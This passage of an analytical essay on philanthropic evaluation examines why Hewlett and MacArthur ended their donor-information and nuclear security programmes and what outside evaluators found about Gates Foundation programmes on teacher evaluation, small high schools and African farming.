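In November 2013, Hewlett decided to end the strategy. The following March it published its reasons in a blog post and a 14-minute video, shortened from one it had made for its board. In the video, Brest said the initiative had made no "discernable or measurable impact" towards its goal.

Grantees heard about the decision well before the public did and had a chance to ask questions. They also received final grants. GiveWell received $200,000 over two years (Hewlett Foundation, *GiveWell*, 2014), which kept its funding at about the usual level. GuideStar received $800,000 over two years (Hewlett Foundation, *GuideStar*, 2015).

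In a letter to the Chronicle, Larry Kramer insisted that the strategy had failed, not the grantees, and said that Hewlett might fund them again under another strategy. Hewlett kept its budget for improving philanthropy and continued to fund research for other foundations. Berger still called the decision "a blow", because so few funders supported this kind of work.

### Old evidence, new decision

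William Schambra, who ran a philanthropy centre at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, did not believe Hewlett's explanation. The donor study that Hewlett cited in 2014 had been available since 2010, but Hewlett carried on at the time, and a year later it began paying Charity Navigator to add more information about results to its ratings. Berger recalled Brest saying in 2012 that this was the most important work in the nonprofit sector. Schambra concluded that Hewlett had really stopped because its president had changed, and complained that it had published only a "severely redacted" version of Arabella's evaluation.

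Schambra disliked the initiative and was glad it ended, but his account of the 2010 study is fair. Hope Consulting called changing donors' behaviour "an uphill battle", but it did not advise funders to give up. It recommended trying simpler methods, such as a seal of approval that charities could display on their own websites.

Twersky replied in a letter to the Chronicle that the whole team had changed, not only the president, and that the new staff had taken a fresh look. By then they also had several more years of experience and Arabella's evaluation. Twersky told Hartnell that she had led the analysis herself and recommended the exit to Kramer and the board.

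This is a reasonable answer. It makes sense to try a different approach for a few years after a discouraging survey, and to stop if an evaluation then finds poor results. But much of the new evidence was in the evaluation, and outsiders could read only part of it. Hewlett had told bidders in 2011 that it might keep some sections private, so the redactions don't suggest that the new leadership was hiding something.

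### Was it a bad strategy or a bad target?

GiveWell made a different criticism in *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett’s Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative*. Its staff praised the way Hewlett treated grantees and explained itself, and agreed that ending the initiative may have been right. But they thought the 10 percent target was unrealistic and unnecessary. They would judge a programme by whether it picked an important problem and supported strong organisations working on it. By that standard they considered the initiative a success, and they predicted that its effect on GiveWell alone would probably justify the whole $12 million.

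GiveWell was not a neutral judge. Hewlett had given it about $100,000 in most years since 2008, as GiveWell disclosed, and GiveWell's argument implies that its own growth was the initiative's best result. Still, the arithmetic supports its complaint about the target.

Hewlett could have missed its target by 99 percent and still spent its money well. If the initiative had reached 1 percent of its target for a single year, information would have influenced $200 million of gifts. If those gifts had done 10 percent more good as a result, the gain would have equaled $20 million of extra donations, which is more than the initiative cost.

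A survey of typical donors would almost certainly not have detected a success of that size. Two hundred million dollars is 0.1 percent of the $200 billion that individuals gave each year, equivalent to four people in a sample of 4,000.

GiveWell's *The Money for Good study* (2010) reanalyzed Hope Consulting's raw data to look for this minority. It estimated that donors who compared several charities gave $4.1 billion a year, and that those who also cared most about how much good each charity did gave $554 million. These figures are rough, but they suggest that $20 billion was out of reach and that a funder could have done well by aiming at a small group of keen donors.

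Lindsay Louie, the Hewlett programme officer who replied to GiveWell, conceded that the target may have been unrealistic, but defended the decision by saying that Hewlett had seen no sign of being "even directionally on track". This is a much better argument than the missed target. If a strategy is sound and only the target is too high, donors should still be changing their behaviour, just more slowly than the funder hoped, whereas a wrong strategy won't change it at all.

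But a funder can apply this test only if it has measured the doubtful step more than once. Hewlett had no good baseline for donor behaviour until 2010, so it would have struggled to tell slow progress from none. Hewlett could also have revised the target when it got the survey results. Brian Walsh of Liquidnet, which had worked with Hewlett on the initiative, suggested in a comment on GiveWell's post that Hewlett should perhaps have changed its benchmarks openly as it learned more.

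Whether past grants were worthwhile is also a separate question from whether to make more. When GiveWell received its first $100,000 from Hewlett in 2008, it was almost unknown and unsure whether it could raise enough to keep going. By 2014 it expected to bring in more than $1.5 million a year, and another $100,000 mattered much less. The early grants may have been excellent even if later ones would have achieved little. If later grants would have achieved little, that was a good reason to stop, whether or not the 10 percent target had been met.

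A funder that wants an inspiring target can also set a minimum, the smallest result that would justify the cost. If better information makes a gift 10 percent more useful, the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative would have needed to influence about $120 million in gifts over its whole life to justify its cost. A board with better uses for the money would set the minimum higher. Evaluators could then have counted only the gifts that Hewlett's grants had changed and told Hewlett whether the initiative had been worth the money, even if it never came close to $20 billion a year.

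## Why did Hewlett and MacArthur stop funding nuclear security?

Hewlett decided in 2013 to stop funding work on nuclear weapons because its priorities had changed and it saw fewer openings for new agreements. At the end of 2020, MacArthur, by then the largest funder in the field, made the same decision. It said it could no longer see how its grants would achieve its goals. The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated both programmes and found that grantees in both had done useful work. MacArthur had good grounds for giving up its goals, but its evaluation gave it no reason to leave the field altogether.

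### Measuring a war that doesn't happen

Hewlett could survey donors to find out whether their habits had changed, but a funder that wants to prevent nuclear war has no such test. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and a foundation's grants reduce it to 0.9 percent. Over seven years, the chance of avoiding one rises from 93.21 percent to 93.87 percent. The world will almost certainly look the same whether or not the grants worked. But if a war would kill 100 million people, the grants would prevent an expected 660,000 deaths.

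Evaluators therefore have to look at the steps meant to make war less likely, such as treaties, and at the earlier steps meant to produce treaties. They rarely do this for foundations. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes the evidence on foundations' policy influence as fragmentary and comprehensive evaluations as scarce.

### What Hewlett got for $24.7 million

Hewlett entered the field when the prospects looked unusually good. In 2007, four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and in 2008 Barack Obama, who took a strong interest in the subject, won the presidency. Hewlett began its Nuclear Security Initiative as an exploratory effort that year, extended it in 2011 and made the last grants in 2014. The 128 grants totalled $24.7 million, and more than half of the money went to five organisations. The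 largest recipient was the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, with $4.5 million.

Hewlett's nuclear security initiative aimed to reduce the risk of a nuclear disaster. Hewlett set more than 100 targets for it, covering relations between the nuclear powers, the safe spread of nuclear energy, and international rules.

ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) draws on interviews with 35 people, 720 reports by grantees and programme officers, articles and websites, and a focus group with four evaluation experts. It assesses where Hewlett had made a difference and where the field had made meaningful progress, but doesn't count how many targets Hewlett had met or judge whether the initiative was worth its cost.

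They found three main achievements. Hewlett had paid for advocacy, communications training and coordination between groups, which helped turn a field dominated by research into one that could run a political campaign. This contributed to American approval of New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that limits long-range nuclear weapons. Hewlett had also paid for the Carnegie Endowment's work on a code of conduct in which companies that sell nuclear power plants accepted common standards. It had also built up expertise in Turkey and Brazil, where few independent groups had worked on nuclear policy.

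The code of conduct is the most convincing of these. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) calls it a rare case in which the evaluators could trace a policy result to a foundation's money. New START had many causes, and the evaluators didn't claim that Hewlett's grants were decisive.

The method favoured Hewlett. Of the 35 people interviewed, 22 were grantees or Hewlett's staff and advisers. Some grantees first described their work on relations with China and within NATO as stalled or unsuccessful. When the interviewers pressed them, they described smaller gains, such as progress towards a common American and Chinese vocabulary for nuclear security. ORS Impact argued that such gains are hard to see and that a list of targets misses them. That may be true, but almost any series of meetings produces gains of this kind, so it is hard to say what result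 would have counted as failure.

The criticism of Hewlett's targets is more persuasive. Some interviewees thought Hewlett kept pursuing American approval of a treaty banning nuclear tests after the political opportunity had passed. Its programme officers judged that more than 80 percent of grants had met their targets, but grantees mostly reported on things they controlled, such as conferences held and papers written. Hewlett's monitoring could therefore show nearly every grant succeeding even as the larger policy goals became unachievable.

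### How Hewlett left

Two of the evaluators and two authors from Hewlett wrote the 2017 article, which appeared in *Exit Strategies*, an issue of the journal The Foundation Review. They attribute the exit to a change in Hewlett's priorities and a judgement that opportunities in nuclear policy had shrunk, but don't say which mattered more. An earlier review had favoured continuing, but then the Fukushima accident dampened hopes for nuclear energy, relations with China cooled and Congress became more deadlocked. They also list Russia's annexation of Crimea, but that happened in 2014, after Hewlett had decided to leave.

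Nuclear security was never one of Hewlett's main programmes, and the foundation had always meant the initiative to be temporary. But it set no end date and didn't make its intentions clear. The extension then led people to hope for another. Other funders told the evaluators that the exit seemed abrupt and opaque. After years of planning together, they had expected Hewlett to consult them before deciding.

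Hewlett gave grantees a year's notice before the final grants. Some of the main ones received more money than usual, and others received grants to fix particular weaknesses, such as poor communications. Grantees still had to divert effort to fundraising during the busy run-up to a framework agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Hewlett also urged other funders to stay in the field. It had recently joined four of them, including MacArthur, in a new partnership to bring fresh ideas and people into nuclear security.

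Since then, Hewlett's staff have presumed that any initiative is temporary, and they are supposed to plan the exit and talk to grantees about it as early as possible. *Exit Strategies* also recommends deciding at the start which events should make staff reconsider a strategy, much as MacArthur's planning questions do.

### MacArthur's bet on a global agreement

MacArthur had worked in the field much longer. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports that it made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million in the four decades from 1984. In December 2015, MacArthur's board endorsed a more specific strategy, the Nuclear Challenges Big Bet. It aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stocks.

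MacArthur's theory of change had three main steps. First, grantees would develop policy proposals, keep rival countries talking and train more experts, which would make officials better informed and more willing to act. Second, governments would strengthen what MacArthur called the nuclear regime (the treaties, rules and habits that restrain nuclear weapons), making it more stable by 2025. Third, that stability would allow governments to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030. By June 2020, MacArthur had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

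Donald Trump's election in 2016 put the middle step in doubt. In 2017, MacArthur's board approved more money to protect existing treaties, and staff expected much of this work only to slow the damage. But MacArthur did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected. The best time to set a new goal was probably then, three years before the evaluation.

### What the evaluators found at MacArthur

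Anne Gienapp of ORS Impact, the first author of the 2017 article on Hewlett, also led the MacArthur team. The evaluators had to answer three questions:

- Did progress so far provide a "line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030?
- Was the theory of change valid, and was it enough to reach those goals?
- Did outside conditions still offer opportunities in the time left?

Between May 2019 and June 2020, they interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, held workshops, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They also used published estimates of global uranium and plutonium stocks.

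*2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found real progress on the first step. Some of the clearest examples were decisions by individual countries. The United States had planned to turn 17 tons of surplus plutonium into reactor fuel at a plant in South Carolina, and grantees had argued for years that other methods of disposal were safer. The projected cost rose from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, and the government stopped the project in 2018. Interviews with officials supported the grantees' account of their influence, although the government might have stopped a project that far over budget anyway.

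Grantees also helped persuade Congress to fund research into submarine fuel that can't easily be used in weapons. Japan adopted some of a grantee's recommendations for managing its plutonium.

MacArthur had also paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear issues in Congress. In the most recent Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. The evaluators rightly called this a correlation, since a senator who already cares about nuclear policy is more likely to want a fellow who specialises in it.

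Progress on the second step was much weaker. The evaluators had four measures of a stable regime. Two of these, the number of countries with nuclear weapons and the number of weapons in the world, had not changed significantly, but the evaluators couldn't connect this to MacArthur's grants. The other two, the state of the treaties and officials' confidence in them, had worsened. Since the strategy began, the United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and had decided to leave a treaty that allowed observation flights over military sites. United Nations efforts to ban the production of weapons materials had also stalled.

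Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. They saw no path to the 2030 agreement either. They suggested several possible reasons, including a hostile political climate, gaps in their own data and weaknesses in the theory of change. Grantees could inform officials and keep conversations going, but could do little to make a president want a treaty. The grants also covered so many topics that the evaluators struggled to see their combined effect.

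### What the line of sight test can tell a funder

The evaluators used "line of sight" to mean a clear likelihood, based on progress so far, that the strategy would achieve its later results. The test is useful because a foundation doesn't have to wait until 2030 to find out that it has failed.

But the test has no threshold for how likely success must be. A strategy with a 10 percent chance of producing a global ban on weapons materials would fail it, yet might be an excellent choice for a funder that practises hits-based giving. The evaluators didn't estimate the chance of such a ban or its value, and MacArthur hadn't asked them to.

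The answer also depends on when someone asks. The evaluators stopped collecting evidence five months before the 2020 presidential election, and MacArthur's timetable had assumed that a sympathetic president elected that year would need a full term to stabilise the regime. Joe Biden won, and in February 2021, the month MacArthur told its grantees it was leaving, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, which the evaluators had thought doubtful. A year later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the prospects for arms control became worse than before. The verdict on the 2025 goal was probably right, but the evaluators couldn't have foreseen all the reasons.

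The same firm had advised Hewlett in 2015 against judging policy work mainly by its most ambitious targets. In both evaluations, it found useful early progress and stalled treaties. Hewlett had asked what good its money had done, so the firm listed achievements, while MacArthur had asked whether it would reach two very ambitious goals on time, and the firm answered that it would not. The reports therefore differ more because the foundations asked different questions than because one spent its money better.

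### From one strategy to the whole field

In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation says that the evaluation did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that any broader use of the findings is a misuse. The foundation then left the whole field, where it estimated that it had supplied about 45 percent of philanthropic money.

Critics objected that MacArthur could have replaced the failing strategy with a better one. The evaluators had identified opportunities to support diplomacy, bring in a wider range of people, develop alternatives to deterrence (the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack), and explore the links between nuclear and climate policy. MacArthur took up most of these ideas, but only for its final grants.

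Valerie Chang, who led MacArthur's nuclear team, publicly explained the decision in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. She said that data from several sources, including grantees and experts, had shown no clear path to the Big Bet's ultimate goal. MacArthur had acted on these findings after the bet's midpoint review. The foundation also told Politico (2021) that the evaluation was only one of several factors.

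This is a good explanation for ending the Big Bet. MacArthur's other three Big Bets were also temporary, so it didn't single out nuclear weapons. But this doesn't explain why MacArthur left a field it had funded for three decades before the Big Bet began. None of these statements compares further nuclear grants with whatever MacArthur would fund instead.

Some people in the field suspected that changes inside MacArthur mattered more than the evaluation. The president who launched the Big Bets had left in 2019, and by mid-2020 the foundation's lead nuclear officer had also left, so few people remained to argue for the programme. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. A new president is entitled to prefer other causes, and Hewlett named its own change of priorities as a reason for leaving. If MacArthur's priorities had also changed, saying so would have been more useful to other funders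 than using the phrase "line of sight", because one foundation's change of priorities is no reason for another to avoid the field.

MacArthur's own history is another reason to be careful with the test. In November 2024, the foundation published *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, an interview with Kennette Benedict, who ran its peace and security programme from 1991 to 2005. In it, Benedict, Platz and Schlater discuss how the work began and what it achieved, but not why it ended.

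Benedict recalls that in the 1980s MacArthur paid for fellowships for young scholars, partly because a board member hoped they would ask established experts "rude questions". MacArthur later funded research on how rival countries could cooperate to make each other safer. Around 1992, experts it supported discussed the idea with senators at meetings it also helped to fund. These discussions led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States helped Russia dismantle weapons after the Cold War.

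No evaluator in 1984 could have foreseen that a fellowship would lead to that programme, which depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The funder picked out this one success, so it doesn't show that such grants usually succeed. But it suggests that a foundation can do a lot of good by supporting people with useful ideas until a political opportunity arises, even if nobody can predict when that will happen.

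### The final $30 million

MacArthur planned about $30 million of final grants before making its decision, according to its report *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It divided most of the money between four aims and hired ORS Impact again to evaluate the results. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, wrote that these grants focused less on specific policy results and more on strengthening the field. The ratings below come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

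| Aim of the final grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The evaluators held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half with grantees. Their rating of "good" for the last aim looks generous. All ten organisations had taken steps to raise money, but fewer than half had found any replacement for MacArthur's grants, and most worried about keeping up their current work. Grantees working on deterrence had started a network of researchers, but two years was too short to produce much research.

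The exit also undercut some of the final grants. MacArthur was paying to bring women and people of colour into the field while reducing the money available to employ them. A few grantees reported that these newcomers were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

MacArthur's staff learned much the same lessons about planning early and communicating clearly as Hewlett had published in 2017, after its own exit from nuclear security.

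### What happened to the field's money

The largest funder in a field is harder to replace than a minor one, because its grantees all approach the same few remaining funders at once. If MacArthur supplied 45 percent of the money, the other funders would have had to give 82 percent more to replace it. Some organisations had few other sources of support. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a think tank that works on arms control, credited MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation, with making the center's work possible (Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*).

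The 45 percent figure may be too high for a typical year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used a database kept by peace and security funders, which showed foundations giving about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, or roughly a third. On those figures, the other foundations would have had to increase their giving by 47 percent to replace MacArthur's.

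Alexandra Toma, who had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, expected new money to fill most of the gap. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. That would leave the field about $5 million a year short after 2023, if the other funders changed nothing. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", partly because MacArthur's large and flexible grants were hard to replace. Toma also saw an opportunity for reform, because some funders had kept favourite organisations alive for years without giving them enough to do good work. Toma thought some of those groups might do better to merge or close.

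The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* includes yearly totals from the same database, and these show why estimates of MacArthur's share differ so much.

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

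MacArthur's average of $15 million would have been 18 percent of the total in 2018 and 45 percent in 2020. Most of the fall in the total came before MacArthur announced its exit, so the exit can't have caused all of it. Some of the fall may not be real, because foundations report their own grants and the data for the latest years may have been incomplete. Multi-year grants can also make a single year look unusually large.

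MacArthur made its last nuclear payments at the end of 2023 and closed the programme in 2024. By then the evaluators described a field with fewer resources, where a couple of the main organisations thought they or the whole field were in crisis and a couple were confident about the future. The evaluators' interviews ended in July 2024 and the yearly totals stop at 2021, so neither shows whether new donors had filled the gap by 2026.

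## What did outside evaluators find when they tested Gates Foundation programmes?

The Gates Foundation doesn't expect its teams to evaluate whole strategies, but it has paid outside researchers to test some of its largest programmes. The most thorough test found that a $575 million attempt to improve teaching in American schools made little difference to how much students learned. Gates's small high schools in New York did better in later studies than the foundation's verdict on small schools would suggest. Its farming programme in Africa missed its main goal, but critics and supporters still disagree about how much good it did.

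### How the teaching programme was supposed to work

The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching began in the 2009–10 school year. The Gates Foundation gave grants to three school districts and to four networks of charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of the local district. The districts were Hillsborough County in Florida, Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, and Memphis in Tennessee, which merged with Shelby County during the programme. The charter networks, all in California, were Alliance, Aspire, Green Dot and Partnerships to Uplift Communities.

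Each site agreed to rate its teachers on at least two measures. A principal or trained colleague watched lessons and scored them against a written standard. The site also measured how much each teacher's students improved on tests, often by comparing their scores with those predicted from their earlier results (a "value-added" score). It then combined the two measures into one rating, which was supposed to guide hiring, training, pay and dismissal. The foundation expected this to produce better teachers, give low-income minority students more of them, and so raise test scores and graduation rates.

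Gates paid $212 million of the $575 million (Will 2018, *'An Expensive Experiment'*). Most of the rest came from the sites' own budgets and federal grants. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues 2019) later put the total at $597 million and Gates's share at $237 million. The $575 million excludes the time staff spent on the evaluations. The researchers valued that time at about $73 million in 2014–15 alone.

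### How the evaluators estimated its effects

The Gates Foundation hired RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and the American Institutes for Research (AIR) to follow the programme for six years. Because the participating districts weren't chosen at random, the evaluators compared how results changed over time in their schools and in similar non-participating schools in the same states, a method called difference in differences.

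Suppose the share of students passing a test rises from 50 to 58 percent in the Gates schools and from 52 to 57 percent in the others. The Gates schools gained 8 points and the others 5, so by this method, the programme's estimated effect is 3 points.

This removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a harder state test, but not the effect of something that happens only in the participating district, such as a merger. It also can't show which part of the programme helped or hurt, because each site introduced the ratings, bonuses and training together.

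The comparison schools were also changing how they judged teachers, because three of the four states introduced their own high-stakes teacher evaluations during the same years. The evaluators therefore measured what the Gates programme added to these state reforms. If the reforms helped the comparison schools, the programme would look less effective than it was.

A later study makes this less of a worry. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of such reforms across the country by comparing states that adopted them at different times. The average effect on test scores was close to zero, and they could rule out a gain as small as 0.017 standard deviations, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The state reforms therefore probably did little for the comparison schools either, though a national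 average can hide differences between states.

### What the programme achieved

The final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the programme had missed its goals for achievement and graduation, particularly for low-income minority students.

| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Test scores, 2014–15 | Of 11 estimates, 8 showed no significant effect. High school English improved in Pittsburgh and the charter networks; maths in grades 3–8 got worse in the charter networks |
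| Graduation and dropout | Not dramatically different from similar schools |
| Low-income minority students' access to good teachers | No general improvement, and a decline in Hillsborough |
| Keeping effective teachers | No more likely to stay than before |
| Losing ineffective teachers | More likely to leave than before, but sites dismissed only about 1 percent of teachers for poor performance in 2015–16 |

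In all three districts, low-income black and Hispanic students had started out with teachers who were about as effective as other students' teachers, or slightly more so, according to Chalkbeat's *The Gates Foundation bet big on teacher evaluation*. Reformers had believed that these students tended to have weaker teachers, so the programme was trying to close a gap that did not exist in these districts, at least by the evaluators' measure. The evaluators worked this out from data collected before the reforms, so Gates could probably have checked it before making the grants.

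The ratings may have made access worse. Central office staff in Hillsborough reported that teachers turned down bonuses for moving to high-need schools because they expected lower value-added scores there.

The results had looked more hopeful in 2016, when RAND announced "signs of progress" in a press release, *Interim Findings on Teacher Reform Effort Show Small Positive Impact*. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found that most effects up to 2013–14 were insignificant or negative, but that five of six estimates for test scores were rising. In Pittsburgh, students in grades 3 to 8 gained the equivalent of about two and a half months of learning in maths, but a year later that effect was no longer significant. RAND's press release put too much weight on one good year after several poor ones, which was weak evidence of a trend.

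### Why didn't better ratings lead to better teaching?

The evaluators could show that the programme had missed its goals, but not why. They suggested that the sites may not have carried it out fully, outside events may have interfered, the effects may have needed more time, or the theory of change may have been wrong. Examining the programme step by step narrows down these explanations somewhat.

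The sites built the rating systems, but the ratings soon stopped distinguishing good teachers from bad ones. By the end, most sites classed only 1 to 2 percent of their teachers as ineffective. In Pittsburgh, a substantial number of teachers had received low ratings in the first two years, when the ratings had few consequences. The teachers' union objected, and the district lowered the thresholds at least once to put fewer teachers at risk. Principals also had reasons to rate generously, since they had to keep working with the teachers they rated. The evaluators found some evidence that ratings rose because of more generous scoring rather than better teaching.

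The later steps went no better. Sites struggled to match training to each teacher's weaknesses, and they generally neither required teachers to attend nor checked whether it helped. In Hillsborough, 90 percent of teachers agreed that outstanding teachers deserved extra pay, but only 32 percent said the district's pay scheme motivated them to improve.

This looks like a failure of implementation, but it is hard to classify, like the example of the apples that nobody ate. A plan that requires principals to give colleagues ratings that could get those colleagues fired depends on a theory about how principals behave. Brian Stecher, who led the evaluation, described a conflict between using the ratings to hold teachers to account and using them to help teachers improve. None of the sites fully resolved this conflict.

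Other researchers disagreed about whether the problem was the reforms or how they were carried out. Daniel Goldhaber, whose research centre receives Gates funding, told Will that the findings undermined only the belief that there was the political will to carry out the programme, not the research behind it. Matthew Kraft of Brown University pointed out to Chalkbeat that these districts had been very well placed to carry out the reforms properly, which suggests that the reforms themselves had limited potential.

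Kraft's explanation seems more convincing, because seven sites with a lot of money and expert help had much the same problems. The 2023 version of the national study, which Kraft co-wrote, also found little evidence that more rigorous rating systems did better. But studies of Chicago, Cincinnati and Washington, D.C. found more positive effects, so rating teachers can probably help in some places.

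### A harsher reading

In *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* (2018), a blog post that Education Next republished, Jay Greene argued that the evaluators' report had softened "null to negative" results. The report's summary covered only the final year and treated each site separately. Greene, who headed the education reform department at the University of Arkansas, expected an analysis combining all the sites and years to show significant harm to test scores.

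Greene also found, in a separate appendix on graduation and dropout, that Pittsburgh's dropout rate had fallen by 1.3 to 3.5 percent, depending on the year. But graduation rates had fallen by as much as 15.7 percent in Shelby County and 6.6 percent in the charter networks, and Hillsborough's dropout rate had risen by about 1.5 percent in one year.

Greene is right that "not dramatically better" is a generous way to describe results that were sometimes worse. The charge that the programme did more harm than good is less well supported. It rests on a prediction of what a combined analysis would show, and nobody had run that analysis. The largest losses were in Shelby County, where two school systems merged during the programme. Any harm from the merger would appear in a difference-in-differences estimate as an effect of the programme. Memphis was also doing significantly worse than its comparison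 schools in the programme's first years, when the new policies had had little time to affect students.

Greene put the true cost at more than $1 billion by assuming that staff spent as much time on evaluations in each of seven years as they did in 2014–15. This is probably too high, because the sites needed time to set up their rating systems. But the reforms did take up a lot of staff time that the headline figure excludes.

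### How Gates responded

Allan Golston, who ran the foundation's American programmes, said in a statement that the work had led to important conversations and that the foundation had "taken these lessons to heart", without specifying the lessons. Bill Gates had already announced in October 2017, eight months before the final report came out, that the foundation would stop investing directly in teacher evaluation. The announcement came after preliminary results had shown no widespread gains. The foundation planned to spend $1.7 billion on schools, with a focus on better curricula and networks of schools that share what works.

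So the interim findings came in time to affect the main decision, but the final report came too late. It was more useful to school districts, state governments and other donors, who could read a detailed account of an expensive failure. RAND and AIR later studied why some schools at the same sites had improved more than others, in *Variation in Improvement Among Schools in the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*.

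### The small schools that did better than Gates thought

The Gates Foundation spent years trying to replace large, struggling high schools with small ones. In his January 2009 annual letter, Bill Gates wrote that many of the small schools the foundation had funded had not significantly improved students' achievement. The foundation began the teaching programme later that year.

New York City had opened 123 small schools that took students regardless of their academic record. The Gates Foundation was their most prominent private funder. Many of the schools had more applicants than places, and the city's admissions system chose between similar applicants partly by lottery. MDRC, a nonprofit research firm, used those lotteries to study 105 of the schools. Students who won and lost the lotteries were alike on average before high school, so any later difference between them should come from the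 schools. Bloom and Unterman explain in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that the students who lost went to more than 200 other high schools. The study therefore compared the small schools with the city's ordinary alternatives, which is a harder test than comparing them with the failing schools they replaced.

Among students who entered high school between 2005 and 2008, 71.6 percent of those in New York City's small schools graduated, compared with 62.2 percent of the control group, according to RealClearEducation's *Small High Schools Post Big Gains* (2014). MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* reports that the schools also raised the share of students who went straight on to college by 9.5 percentage points. Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools* (2019) reported no clear effect on finishing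 college, perhaps because some students take more than four years. A separate team of economists also used the admissions lotteries and found higher graduation rates in a sample of 10,204 students (Blueprints' *Small Schools of Choice*).

The lottery studies don't prove that Gates was wrong about small schools elsewhere. They covered only New York schools popular enough to turn students away, while the foundation was judging schools across the country. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2017) rated the New York evidence just below its top grade because nobody had repeated the result in another place.

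But Bill Gates wrote his letter 18 months before MDRC published its first results in June 2010, and before even the oldest students in the study were due to graduate. The foundation had moved its attention from small schools, which turned out to work at least in New York, to a teaching programme that didn't work. It would have lost little by waiting for the New York results before drawing general conclusions about small schools.

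### A farming programme that both sides could argue about

The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set up the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) in 2006 to help small farmers grow and sell more. It promoted improved seeds and fertiliser, supported the local shops that sold them, and advised governments on farm policy. Its goals for 2020 included doubling the yields and incomes of millions of farming households.

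In 2020, Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, tried to check AGRA's progress using national statistics. In its 13 main countries, yields of staple crops had risen by only 18 percent in 12 years, and the number of undernourished people had risen by about 30 percent. These figures make it very unlikely that AGRA transformed farming across those countries. They don't measure its effect on the farmers it reached, because they also include everyone it didn't reach and are affected by droughts, wars and food prices.

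Mathematica, an American research firm, evaluated AGRA's work from 2017 to 2021 for the Gates Foundation. Its 2022 report found that AGRA had not met its main goal of higher incomes and better food security for 9 million small farmers. African farming and faith groups that had long opposed AGRA saw this as confirmation that donors should stop funding it. The evaluation couldn't settle some of their other objections, such as that AGRA's approach makes farmers dependent on bought seed and chemicals, and that African farmers should choose their own methods. The foundation continued to fund AGRA.

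AGRA's effect is hard to measure partly because it worked through whole markets and governments. If it persuades a ministry to approve new seeds faster, farmers all over the country may benefit, including those an evaluator would want to use as a comparison group. An evaluation of particular villages could then miss a national effect, and evaluators can't separate AGRA's effect from everything else in national statistics.

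### What made a clear verdict possible

The evaluators of the teaching programme could measure its main outcomes using test scores and graduation records that states already collected. The people being evaluated had much less control over these numbers than over the teacher ratings. If the evaluators had relied on the sites' own ratings, they might have reported a great success, because those ratings kept going up.

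The evaluators also had a comparison group. Hillsborough's graduation rate reached a record high, which a district spokeswoman attributed to stronger teaching. Without similar schools for comparison, Gates might have accepted that explanation. New York's lotteries gave MDRC a better comparison, because chance decided which of two similar applicants got a place.

The third advantage was that Gates could learn the result while it was still deciding what to fund in education, because a student who starts high school either graduates or doesn't within a few years. The evaluation of MacArthur's nuclear grants had no comparison group, and the agreement MacArthur wanted was still ten years away.

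## What does a published failure report contain?

A failure report should measure what a programme achieved, as an evaluation like RAND's does, and also explain how the foundation came to make decisions it now regrets. The three best-known examples come from the Hewlett Foundation, the James Irvine Foundation in California and the Northwest Area Foundation, which works in eight states from Minnesota to Oregon. Each describes a long and expensive attempt to help poor communities. Irvine's is the most useful because it shows what staff told the board, when the first problems appeared and how much the foundation spent before it acted on them.

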